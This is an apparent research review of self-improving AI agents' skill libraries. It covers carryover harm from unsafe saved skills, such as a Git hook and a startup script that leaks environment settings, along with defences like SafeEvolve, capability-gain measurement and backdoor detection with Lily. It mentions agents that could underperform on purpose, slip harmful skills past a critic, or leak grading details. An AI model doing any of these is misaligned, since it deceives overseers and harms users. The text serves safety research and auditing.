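Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with each of five published methods of updating a library, and Hermes with its built-in method as well, for a total of 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 loaded an unsafe skill and 15 caused carryover harm (14 according to the second judge). In a survey mainly about attacks, Lin and colleagues also report that planted harmful content persisted in all 40 of their test scenarios on one self-improving agent.

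To check that the harm came from the harmful requests, the researchers replaced them with harmless ones and kept everything else the same, including the number of updates. The average rate of harm in the new session was 1.5 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent in the main experiment. Each figure covers 1,575 runs. The agents completed a similar share of their tasks in both cases, 52.9 per cent after harmless requests and 50.1 per cent after harmful ones.

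Shao and colleagues found unsafe outcomes in most of their cases after ordinary requests, while Mao and colleagues rarely found harm after harmless work, but the two studies tested for different things. Shao and colleagues chose second tasks that would expose a carelessly written tool, and counted a case as unsafe if the agent left a vulnerability open. Mao and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent completed a specific harmful goal, such as sending private files to an outside address. An agent's library could easily contain many exploitable faults and still score close to zero on Mao and colleagues' measure.

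In the Git-hook episode, Claude Code wrote the harmful hook for the first user whether or not it had a library. When a later user asked for the standard hooks, Claude Code with a library updated by a method called AutoSkill followed the saved skill and wrote another harmful hook. Without a library, it wrote a hook that only copied local templates.

The same episode included an ordinary request to package a service in a container with the company's "standard" self-registration. The agent without a library searched for the convention and wrote nothing. The agent with the library finished the job, but its startup script also sent all the environment settings in the registration message. A manager who compared the two agents by tasks completed would have preferred the one with the library.

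Across the experiment, updating the library raised the completion of harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and of harmful tasks in 17. The judge gave the Git-hook skill the top score of 5 for unsafe content and 4 out of 5 for how legitimate it looked, where a 4 means that only a security-focused reviewer would find the step suspicious.

### What changed the rate

Mao and colleagues varied the number of harmful requests for two combinations, Claude Code with AutoSkill and Hermes with its own method. The average rate of harm in the new session was 16.0 per cent with no harmful requests, 35.3 per cent after the first of three blocks of them, and 41.3 per cent after all three. Most of the increase came from the first block, so an auditor can't assume that a library is safe just because harmful requests have been rare.

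The absolute rates in this experiment are harder to trust than the increase. The rate was 16.0 per cent before any harmful request, and the paper does not explain why. It should have been close to zero, as it was for agents without a library and in the control with harmless requests. With all nine harmful requests, Claude Code with AutoSkill reached 34.7 per cent, but the highest rate for AutoSkill on any agent in the main experiment was 29.3 per cent.

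During the learning period, the agents did extra harm on 40.7 per cent of the harmless tasks when the harmful blocks came first and on 19.8 per cent when they came last. The rate in the new session was about the same for both orders, so the final libraries were about equally dangerous. Someone who only watched the agents' behaviour during the learning period would therefore have seen much less of the problem when the harmful blocks came last. Mixing harmful and harmless tasks within an update made little difference.

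The rate of harm also varied with the update method. With EvoSkill, between 25.3 and 30.7 per cent of new-session tasks ended in harm, depending on the agent. With SkillOpt, none did on any agent, although it did write unsafe skills.

The set-up partly explains EvoSkill's result. EvoSkill learns from failures, and the researchers counted a harmful request as a failure if the agent did not carry it out. When the agent refused or fell short, the method therefore tried to write a skill that would help it succeed next time. The researchers also labeled completed harmful requests as successes for two other methods, SkillsVote and SkillOpt. Similar feedback could occur in real use, because many systems learn from satisfied users, and a user who asks for something harmful and gets it will probably be satisfied. AutoSkill does not use success or failure, and it still produced carryover harm on all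 four agents.

All the agents ran on a single model, MiniMax-M2.7, which also wrote the skills. Even without a library, it completed 44 to 65 per cent of the harmful requests. A model that refused more harmful requests would give most of these methods less harmful material to save, so the rates may not carry over to other models. The differences between agents are more informative, because they must come from the software around the model.

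### Harm without an obviously harmful file

Some of Mao and colleagues' results suggest that not all carryover harm comes from skills that a reader could recognize as unsafe, so an auditor may not be able to prevent all of it by reading the library. For EvoSkill on OpenClaw, 28.0 per cent of new-session tasks ended in harm, but the agent had loaded a skill rated unsafe in only 25.3 per cent. In one episode, two of the three tasks ended in harm although no unsafe skill was recorded as loaded. The judge of skills may have underrated a skill's danger, the software may have missed a file that the agent read, or the judge of harm may have been wrong. An audit that relied on the same ratings and records would have missed these cases whatever the reason.

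Shao and colleagues found a larger effect with an agent that saves notes on strategy. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarizing what had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Because the researchers compared having notes with having none, part of the drop in refusals may be due to the longer prompt rather than to the notes' content.

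Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and to decide independently raised its refusal rate to 66.9 per cent, still far below its original rate.

A workflow can have a similar effect. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, an automatic search improved the steps a system followed to solve programming exercises. The winning version generated three answers independently and then picked or combined the best, a common design that looks harmless. On requests for harmful code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3 per cent to 5.6 per cent. The researchers traced this to the selection step, which tended to select more detailed answers. It chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated this by printing a message.

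That workflow contained no malicious line, but an auditor could have found the problem by running the same harmful requests before and after the change. The effect can also appear suddenly. In a 100-round customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour was stable until round 60 and then got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. An auditor who tests at long intervals would miss a change like this until the next test.

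### Checking skills when the agent writes and reuses them

Mao and colleagues also designed a defence, SafeEvolve, which wraps around an existing update method. It works as follows:

1. The update method proposes a new or revised skill.
2. A model acting as a critic reads the proposal together with its lineage, a record of where the skill came from, how it has changed, what earlier audits found and what happened when agents used it. The critic gives a risk score between 0 and 1 and marks the unsafe passages.
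3. A second model edits the marked passages. It may delete them or narrow a rule that is too general, but it may not add anything.
4. The critic reads the edited version. If the skill still loads and its risk score is lower, it replaces the proposal. The editor gets at most two attempts. If both fail, the original proposal enters the library with the audit attached.
5. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by estimated usefulness minus risk, u(s) − ρ(s).
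6. If a task ends in harm, every skill that the agent loaded for it receives a mark. The system retires a skill after two marks or if its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires skills that prove to be of little use.

The lineage lets the critic compare a revision with its ancestors and notice when a requirement to verify something has disappeared, which might not be obvious from the latest text alone. The rule against adding text also makes the editor's work easier to check, because an edit can't introduce a new instruction. But it also prevents the editor from restoring a warning that an earlier rewrite dropped.

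The researchers tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two update methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill, and compared it with several alternatives. SecureClaw applies fixed security rules to the agent's set-up. ClawKeeper combines safety skills, plug-ins and a separate program that monitors the agent. A "utility-only" version manages the library as SafeEvolve does, but assesses skills only for usefulness, not for danger. The table gives the results for the new session, averaged over the two update methods, with 150 runs per row.

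| Defence | Loaded an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Utility-only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, 40.7 per cent compared with 53.3 per cent. SafeEvolve kept utility within 0.4 points only during the learning period, as the abstract makes clear, but the paper's introduction lists this result as a contribution without that qualification.

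SafeEvolve-UP is a variant meant to keep more of the useful content. Its editor must preserve each skill's structure and harmless steps. The system tests each edited skill on a small set of harmless tasks, and if performance drops too far, it puts the original into a reversible quarantine. If a skill causes trouble, the system first lowers its ranking, then quarantines it, and finally retires it. The variant recovered most of the lost utility, with harm at 5.3 per cent.

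SecureClaw had lower harm and higher utility than SafeEvolve-UP. Compared with SafeEvolve, it caused only one more harmful run in 150 and completed many more tasks. On these figures alone, SecureClaw, the simpler defence, looks like the better choice. But SafeEvolve did much more to keep unsafe skills from being loaded, which could matter with a model that follows loaded skills more closely.

The results also differ between the two update methods, which the averages combine. With EvoSkill, every defence cut harm from 28.0 per cent to below 3 per cent, including the utility-only version, which did not check for danger. With AutoSkill, the utility-only version and ClawKeeper did not reduce harm, while SafeEvolve cut it from 14.7 to 6.7 per cent and SecureClaw cut it to 9.3 per cent. The last two results differ by two runs out of 75, which is very little evidence that SafeEvolve works better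 than fixed rules.

The researchers removed parts of SafeEvolve one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the editor, harm in the new session rose from 4.0 to 7.3 per cent. Without the marks, harm during the learning period rose from 4.4 to 8.2 per cent of the harmless tasks. Without retirement for safety reasons, the agent loaded unsafe skills twice as often, but harm rose only to 5.3 per cent and the agent completed 60.7 per cent of its tasks. Retirement therefore seems to account for much of the lost utility.

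Retirement also depends on a person or a model recognizing the harm. In the payroll example, the script would get no mark until a person noticed the copy in the shared folder. The experiment's harmful requests came from users, and no agent was trying to get a bad skill past the critic. An agent with that aim could write a skill whose harm is hard to notice, and the skill's count would stay at zero.

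### Faults in self-written safety checks

An agent can also write tools meant to keep it safe. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system in which a model writes a short Python program when it meets a new kind of risk. The program takes the user's request and the agent's intended action and reports whether it has found a danger. The system merges the program with a similar one from its library if there is one, runs the result in a sandbox, and has a model audit it before saving it.

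The instructions for writing these checks listed ten common weaknesses to avoid, such as storing sensitive information in plain text, but the first drafts often had them. On average, more than 20 per cent of the drafts written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o were vulnerable, and the rate was 50 per cent for the checks that GPT-4o wrote for tasks with internet-connected devices. In one case, a user asked an agent to analyse genetic data for the risk of Alzheimer's disease and share the results with a doctor. The first draft of the check meant to protect the user wrote sensitive information into a log file.

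Yang and colleagues suggest that the model focuses on whether a check detects the danger and neglects whether the check itself is secure. A reviewer may make the same mistake, because a tool meant to protect seems unlikely to have a fault. Such a tool also handles exactly the requests that involve sensitive material.

If the audit finds a weakness, the system repairs the check and audits it again, up to three times, and discards it if it still fails. Among DeepSeek's checks for programming tasks, the vulnerable share fell from 44.8 to 8.2 per cent. A model judged which checks were vulnerable, so the researchers also asked four security specialists who had not worked on the system to inspect samples without seeing the model's verdicts. The specialists found vulnerabilities in 86 of 360 checks from before the audit (24 per cent) and 26 of another 360 from after the repairs (7 per cent).

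The audit removed many faults, but it was not very independent, because the same underlying model wrote, audited and repaired the checks, with different instructions for each job. The model missed 12 of the 86 vulnerable checks (14%) that specialists found in samples from before the audit, and 6 of 26 (23%) in samples from after the repairs. These numbers are small, but the share of misses would be expected to rise if the repairs mainly removed faults that the model could detect.

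## Measurements of how much ability a library adds

A library with no faults can still change a safety assessment, because the agent may be able to do things with it that the model can't do alone. Suppose a company tests the office agent in January and finds that it can't get into the payroll system. By June the agent has saved two hundred scripts. The January result still describes the model alone, but it may no longer describe the agent, which can now use those scripts.

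To measure what the library adds, an auditor subtracts one score from another:

G = S(M, L; T) − S(M, ∅; T)

S is the share of tasks in T that the agent completes, M is the model, L is the library and ∅ is an empty library. The scaffold, time limit and spending limit must be the same for both scores, since extra time alone can raise a score. T must also exclude every task that the agent built the library from, because an agent that had saved the answers to those tasks would get them all right and might be no better at anything else.

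### Three tests

Removing the whole library measures G directly. Removing tools one at a time is a poor way to find out which ones matter. If two tools do the same job, removing either one doesn't change the score, because the agent uses the other. If a job worth 8 points needs two tools, removing either one lowers the score by 8, so adding up the losses gives 16.

Giving the library to a weaker model shows how much of the ability is in the files. A script that works for any caller should help a weak model about as much as a strong one, or more. If only the strong model benefits, the files probably hold hints that take skill to apply. The test also helps when an untrusted agent might do badly on purpose, because auditors can try the same tools with a weaker model they trust.

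Repeating the measurement as the library grows shows how fast the agent's ability is rising, and so how long an earlier test result is likely to remain accurate.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of 100 new office tasks that each model completes.

| Library | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 40 | 15 |
| 20 tools | 44 | 22 |
| 50 tools | 51 | 33 |
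| 100 tools | 60 | 45 |

With 100 tools, the library adds 20 points to the stronger model's score and 30 to the weaker one's. The weaker model with the library (45) also beats the stronger model without it (40), so the files hold much of the ability. The stronger model gains about one point for every five tools. If the company's safety argument assumes that the agent stays below 70, the agent would reach that score after roughly fifty more tools at this rate, or possibly sooner if one new tool completes a useful combination.

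Detecting a small gain reliably takes more than 100 tasks. If the stronger model uses the 20-tool library to complete nine tasks it failed before, but now fails five it used to complete, the net gain is 4 points. The standard error of that gain is about 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Skills written by people and skills written by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the removal test on 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity. Each task comes with skills that people wrote. The skills have to cover a class of problems, and the benchmark's checks reject any that contain a task's file names or expected outputs. A script marks each attempt pass or fail. Eighteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

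The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example by leading the agent to follow a complicated procedure when a simple one would have worked.

Li and colleagues also report a normalized gain, which divides the improvement by the room that was left for it:

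g = (S with skills − S without) / (1 − S without)

The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from 46.8 to 66.5 per cent with the skills, which removed 37 per cent of its failures (g = 19.7 / 53.2). The g value is useful for comparing a strong model with a weak one, but an auditor checking an agent against a fixed ceiling needs the plain score.

One result comes close to the weaker-model test. MiniMax M2.7, the model that Mao and colleagues used in their study of carryover harm, passed 18.1 per cent of tasks alone and 34.9 per cent with the skills. That is just above GLM 5.1 without skills (32.7 per cent) but well below GPT-5.5 without them, so the skills made up for part of the difference between models.

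For three combinations, the researchers also tested skills the agent had written itself. They split the work into two sessions. In the creator session, an agent received the task without the human-written skills. It also received Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and was told to write skills for this type of task without solving the task itself. In the solver session, a fresh agent received the task and the new skills, but none of the creator's reasoning. The researchers wanted the creator's knowledge to reach the solver only through files, as in a real library.

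| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The human-written skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points, and the self-written ones cost 8.1 to 11.5. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small number of runs, mostly chosen for their extreme differences. In ten of twelve runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the new skills. With Claude Code, the two sessions shared one sandbox, and on one task the creator used up the attempt before the solver had produced anything. In another case the creator wrote, as a warning, that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres. The solver trusted this and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The researchers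 later changed the marking script to accept millimetres too, so this example is weaker than it first looks.)

These explanations don't fully account for the loss. A solver that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none, yet Codex and Gemini CLI lost more than 11 points. Missing runs could explain only a little of this, since 3 of 261 were missing for Codex and 8 for Gemini CLI. Perhaps the runs the researchers read weren't typical, or something else in the set-up lowered the scores. The result is good evidence that skills written in one go didn't help these agents, but a poor estimate of how much harm the content of the skills did.

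The clearest success for a self-written skill came from leakage. The skill's creator had worked inside the sandbox used for marking, and the skill named the faulty components and listed the items that the marking script would check. The solver passed every time with it, while agents with the human-written skill always failed. Such a skill adds nothing on other tasks, so T has to consist of new tasks.

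An earlier version of the paper, *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives a much smaller loss for self-written skills, 1.3 points. It tested older models, which were prompted to write down relevant procedures and then solve the task in the same session, so they didn't have to find their own notes later. The earlier figure therefore measures whether writing notes before starting helps an agent, while the later one measures whether such notes help a fresh agent. The 1.3-point figure is the average change over the five combinations that ran both conditions, which ranged from a loss of 5.6 points for GPT-5.2 to a gain of 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. (Subtracting the two averages in the paper's results gives a loss of 3.3 points, but one of them includes two Gemini combinations that never ran the self-written condition.)

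### Skills that agents test and revise

In both versions, the agent wrote its skills without any testing. Agents do much better when they can test a skill and rewrite it. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes four different plans for a practice version of the task, and four fresh agents each try one. The first agent compares the successful attempts with the failures and writes a skill that contains what the successful agents knew. A separate agent audits the skill for answers copied from the practice task and for signs that a user might never open it. Four more agents then attempt the practice task with the skill installed, and the first agent corrects whatever misled them and adds whatever was missing. The final test uses a different version of the task.

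In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent follows a written procedure for improving skills, and this procedure is itself a skill that the agent can improve in the same way. An independent reviewer has to accept each revision before the agent can select it, and the agent gets at most four revisions per skill.

The table gives both papers' results on 83 SkillsBench tasks. The Claude Opus 4.6 column comes from Zhang and colleagues and the GPT-6 Luna column from Tao and colleagues.

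| Skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| Self-written, no revision | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Adapted version of Anthropic's skill-writing skill | 33.9% | 48.0% |
| Human-written | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| SkillEvolver, one pass | 48.2% | not tested |
| SkillEvolver, two passes | 56.9% | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ without improving its own procedure | not tested | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ | not tested | 60.7% |

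Scores in the two columns aren't comparable with each other or with SkillsBench's own scores. For example, Tao and colleagues counted an attempt as a pass if it earned any reward, which is looser than requiring it to pass every check.

Unlike one-shot writing, revision gave the author evidence from agents that had used the skill, so it could see where an instruction had misled them. The author could also discard a revision that didn't help, whereas a one-shot author keeps whatever it writes. Both revision procedures also check whether an agent opens the skill, which addresses the failure that was common in the SkillsBench runs. The agent in Skill∞ can also rewrite the short description that other agents use to decide whether to load a skill.

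Familiarity with the task doesn't seem to be enough. The adapted version of Anthropic's skill had the same practice task as SkillEvolver and cost more to run ($6.97 per task compared with $3.92), but it reached only 33.9 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the adapted version, though, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run SkillEvolver on 20 tasks that the agent could already solve. They used the agent's score without a skill for those tasks, while the adapted version scored lower than the agent did without a skill on tasks of this kind.

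SkillEvolver's lead over human-written skills also looks fragile. It scored 13.3 points above them in its own paper, but 1.9 points below them when Tao and colleagues ran it with a newer model. Skill∞ beat the human-written skills by 4.3 points overall, but not in every field. In cybersecurity, the agent scored 51.4 per cent both with Skill∞ and with no skill, and 68.6 per cent with the human-written skills. There were only seven cybersecurity tasks, so this is weak evidence either way.

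Skill∞ added 15.2 points, of which 10.4 came from revision alone, before the agent had improved its own procedure. The other 4.8 came from the improved procedure. That procedure is also a persistent artifact, and it affects every skill the agent writes afterwards, so an auditor who reads only the 83 finished skills misses the file with the widest influence.

Revising a skill more times may add more ability. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate was 12.5 per cent without a skill, 47.5 per cent with one revision and 82.5 per cent with eight. Tao and colleagues had picked tasks on which the method already worked well, so the rise would probably be smaller on a typical set.

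Neither paper measures G quite as an auditor would want. Each method built a skill for one task and tested it on another version of that task, so the results show that a revised skill transfers to a closely related task. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not study a shared library. Tao and colleagues also tested their method with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and again beat the human-written skills (66.5 to 61.2 per cent), but they don't report giving one model's finished skills to another. Both methods also depend on a script that marks each practice attempt. Without such a script, rewriting a skill can lose a lot of local knowledge, as happened in Guo and colleagues' thirty rewrites.

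### Finding the right skill in a large collection

An agent can look at all of its skills when it has five, but has to search when it has thousands. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and made the SkillsBench tasks harder in stages. They think the benchmark's human-written skills are too closely fitted to the tasks they were written for. For example, three skills for a task about flooding together gave the API to call, the address of the threshold data and code for counting flood days, which is nearly a solution.

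The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, loaded at the agent's choice | 51.2% |
| The same skills among distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, human-written skills included | 40.1% |
| The same search without the human-written skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

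The gain shrank from 20 points to 3. Part of the loss came from the agent's poor choice of skills. It loaded all the human-written skills in 49 per cent of runs when no others were available, and in 31 per cent when distracting skills were added. More was lost in search, because the best method put only about two thirds of the right skills among its first five results. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in the last search condition than with no skills.

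An agent can recover some of this by rewriting the skills it finds. Claude's score rose from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent when it attempted the task and then combined the useful parts of the retrieved skills into new ones. The score rose only to 42.0 per cent when Claude improved each skill separately without seeing the task. Neither method helped Claude when the human-written skills were removed from the collection. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting amplifies the quality of existing skills but creates little new knowledge.

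The same paper also measures something closer to G, using tasks the skills were not written for. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a general test of 89 command-line tasks and has no skills of its own. Claude scored 57.7 per cent without skills, 61.4 with retrieved skills and 65.5 after rewriting them for the task. These gains of 4 to 8 points are far below the headline figures from SkillsBench, but may well be closer to what a mixed library would add on unfamiliar work.

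To find out how useful a library is, the auditor should let the agent search for skills as it normally would. But this may underestimate the upper limit on ability needed for a safety assessment, because a better search tool, or a user who names the right skill, could suddenly add the rest of the gain. A run in which the agent must load the relevant skills gives a more cautious estimate of that limit. Here the two results differ by 15 points, although the same skills were available in both runs.

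### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Some agents save changes to their own code as well as the tools they build. The best-known early example is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The system began with a simple coding agent that could edit its own source code while the model's weights stayed fixed. It kept an archive of versions, used them to produce new versions, and tested each new one on programming problems. Its score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real repair jobs from public software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes included better file-editing tools and better handling of long inputs.

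The models in that experiment are old now, and the system chose its versions by their scores on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may be specific to those problems. But the improved agent also did better than the original when the researchers replaced its model with others. A successor, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), similarly reports that code written with GPT-5-mini raised the score of the stronger GPT-5. Tao and colleagues note that more recent systems also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to change itself.

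A comparison from September 2026 gives an idea of how much the scaffold, the software around a model, can matter for a current model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent on a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The agent did not write this harness, so the 37-point difference doesn't measure how much a self-built library adds.

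The scaffold also affects how much ability a library adds. In the SkillsBench results, Claude Opus 4.7 without skills scored 43.0 per cent in Claude Code and 42.1 in OpenHands. With the same human-written skills, it scored 61.2 in Claude Code and 53.1 in OpenHands. An auditor who tested the skills only in OpenHands would have measured a gain of 11 points, although the gain in Claude Code was 18.

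### What happens to an assumed ceiling

Some safety arguments rest on inability. The developer shows that the agent fails at some dangerous task, and concludes that light safeguards are enough. If C is the score at which the agent would become dangerous, the test shows that

S(M, ∅; T) < C

but the argument needs

S(M, L(t); T) < C for every t until the next test

where L(t) is the library at time t. The second statement follows from the first only if the library adds less than the margin between the measured score and C. The studies above put the gain at anything from a loss to 27 points, depending on who wrote the skills, how the agent found them and how close the tasks were to those in the library. A margin of 5 points would not cover most of that range.

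An agent that scores zero on a task may still pass it with revised skills. Tao and colleagues looked separately at 19 tasks that the agent never passed, with or without the human-written skills. With its revised skills, it passed 30.5 per cent of attempts on them. An auditor who had tested the agent before the revision would have had good reason to think it could not do these tasks.

These results may not carry over to dangerous tasks. The gains came mostly from office work, programming and data analysis, where a script can grade each attempt. An agent has less to learn from when it can't tell whether it has succeeded, which is probably the case for much dangerous work outside a computer. Breaking into computer systems gives quick feedback, so libraries could grow faster there, but the flat cybersecurity score for Skill∞ doesn't support this.

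Installing a stronger model in the office agent can raise the score in one step, because the new model starts with every script its predecessors saved. Testing the new model with an empty library would miss the effect of those scripts, unless the company also empties and rebuilds the library when it changes models.

### Rules on when to test again

The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for providers of the most capable models to test a model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use, and to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment. A provider must also update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples in the Code include material changes in the model's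 capabilities through access to additional tools and in how other systems use the model. For its most capable models, a provider must update this report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

In principle, a library that added 20 points would meet this test, since saved scripts are additional tools, but in practice it might not. No single script makes a material difference, so someone has to do a cumulative review, comparing the whole library with the state of things at the last report. The duty also falls on the company that provides the model, which may never see a library stored on a customer's computers and would then have no grounds to believe that anything had changed.

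The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for capability tests with the best scaffolds available at the time. It also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as major new features. A feature that lets agents save skills would plausibly count as such a change when OpenAI launches it, but the wording gives no obvious reason to test again a year later, when the libraries are full.

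The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to reassess a model after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities. The company counted those months by the calendar, so it would have had to reassess a model that had built up a library even if no one had measured how much ability the library added. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, is built around Risk Reports, so whether an assessment includes saved tools depends on what the company decides to examine in each report.

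All three documents place their duties on the model's developer. A developer that runs agents on its own work can open and measure the agents' libraries at any time. In the office example, only the customer can do that, and none of the documents requires the customer to.

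## Tests of methods for finding hidden functions in code

A capability test shows what a tool does when an agent uses it as intended. It will usually miss a backdoor, which acts only when the program receives a particular trigger. An auditor can look for a backdoor by reading the code, or by running the program on many inputs to try to trigger it.

A fuzzer tests programs with automatically generated inputs. It makes small changes to earlier inputs and keeps any input that causes the program to run new code. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that modern fuzzers can also split the comparison of a long value into comparisons of single bytes. Each correct byte then counts as progress, so in the ideal case a fuzzer needs at most 20 × 256 = 5,120 guesses to find a twenty-byte trigger, which random inputs would almost never hit. This makes many triggers findable, but it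 doesn't work for every kind.

### How Lily checks a change

Fuzzers usually look for crashes, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one. Lily, which Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli describe in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), instead monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to read a file, open a network connection or start another program. The set of system-call types in one run is the program's profile for that input. Lily ignores the calls' order, number and contents.

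When a program changes, Lily works as follows:

1. It runs the new version on the inputs that the fuzzer kept while checking earlier versions. The resulting profiles are the baseline of normal behaviour.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. Whenever the fuzzer keeps an input, Lily looks for its profile in the baseline.
3. If the profile isn't there, Lily runs the previous version on the same input. If the previous version gives a different profile, Lily raises an alarm.
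4. It traces the alarm to the changed lines that most likely caused it.

If R is the set of inherited inputs and P(x) is the profile for input x, the baseline is B = {P_new(r) : r in R}. Lily raises an alarm for x if

P_new(x) is not in B, and P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x)

Each condition removes a different kind of false alarm. If programmers make a server write every request to a log, the extra system calls appear in nearly every run, so the baseline already includes them. If a rarely used export function has always behaved oddly, the previous version behaves the same way and the second condition fails.

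vsFTPd, a file server, shows the whole process. In 2011 an attacker replaced the official release with one in which a username containing ":)" opened a remote shell with full control of the machine. When Lily checks that release, the fuzzer eventually produces such a username. The server then makes a combination of system calls that it makes for none of the inherited inputs, and the previous release doesn't make that combination for the same username.

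To trace the alarm, Lily records which changed lines ran on the input and uses a debugger to find the lines that made the unusual calls. The two releases differ by 1,407 lines in five files, but Lily's report highlights seven lines in one file. Those seven lines open a network connection and start a shell, so a reviewer can recognize the backdoor quickly. The report also includes the input that triggered the backdoor.

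### Single commits and whole releases

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, including file servers, image libraries and a database. Each program had one backdoor. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks, and the researchers had written the other ten for an earlier benchmark.

The researchers planted each backdoor in one commit and took 432 harmless commits from the projects' histories for comparison. They also took 50 pairs of successive versions that the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu had shipped, and tested each pair with and without a backdoor in the newer version. They ran Lily 20 times on every change, for ten minutes each time.

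| Result | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that caught the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| False alarms on harmless changes | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| False alarms if unusual behaviour is enough | 14% | 20% |
| False alarms if new behaviour is enough | 10% | 58% |

Checking a commit is incremental review, while checking a release is closer to cumulative review because it covers every change since the last version the distribution shipped. At first sight, cumulative review does worse on both detection and false alarms.

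The difference in detection between commit and release runs comes from three programs, ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile. For these three, Lily caught the backdoor in 72 per cent of commit runs but only 40 per cent of release runs. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the low release figures to older test harnesses, the small programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. For the other ten programs, the figures are 95 and 96 per cent. With a good harness, the size of the change seems to have made almost no difference to detection, although some releases differed by more than two million lines.

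Two libsndfile releases set off an alarm in every run, which accounts for 40 of the 43 false alarms in release reviews. One release review also replaces many commit reviews. If each harmless commit has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a hundred such commits have about an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one. The alarms probably aren't independent, since all 17 in the commit reviews came from seven commits, and 12 of them from large merges in PHP. Still, for a release with more than a few dozen commits, checking the whole release could easily produce fewer false alarms than checking each commit.

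The bottom row of the table matters most for designing a cumulative review. Investigating every behaviour added since the last trusted version would raise a false alarm on more than half of harmless releases, because programs acquire many new behaviours between releases. The baseline of normal behaviour removes most of these. An agent's library that has grown for six months would probably cause false alarms for the same reason.

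Lily caught every planted backdoor at least once in its 20 runs. Its lowest detection rate for a commit was 65 per cent, for libsndfile. Two independent runs would raise that to 88 per cent but would also produce more false alarms. Its reports were short, averaging between 1 and 12 lines per program. The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers only 13 backdoors, most of which came from the researchers who built the tool.

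### How many alarms are real

Because harmful commits are rare, most of Lily's alarms can be false even with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent. Suppose that 1 commit in 10,000 contains a backdoor. Of a million commits, 100 are harmful, and Lily catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on about 2,000 of the 999,900 harmless commits, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms are real.

In general, if π is the share of changes that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

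share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

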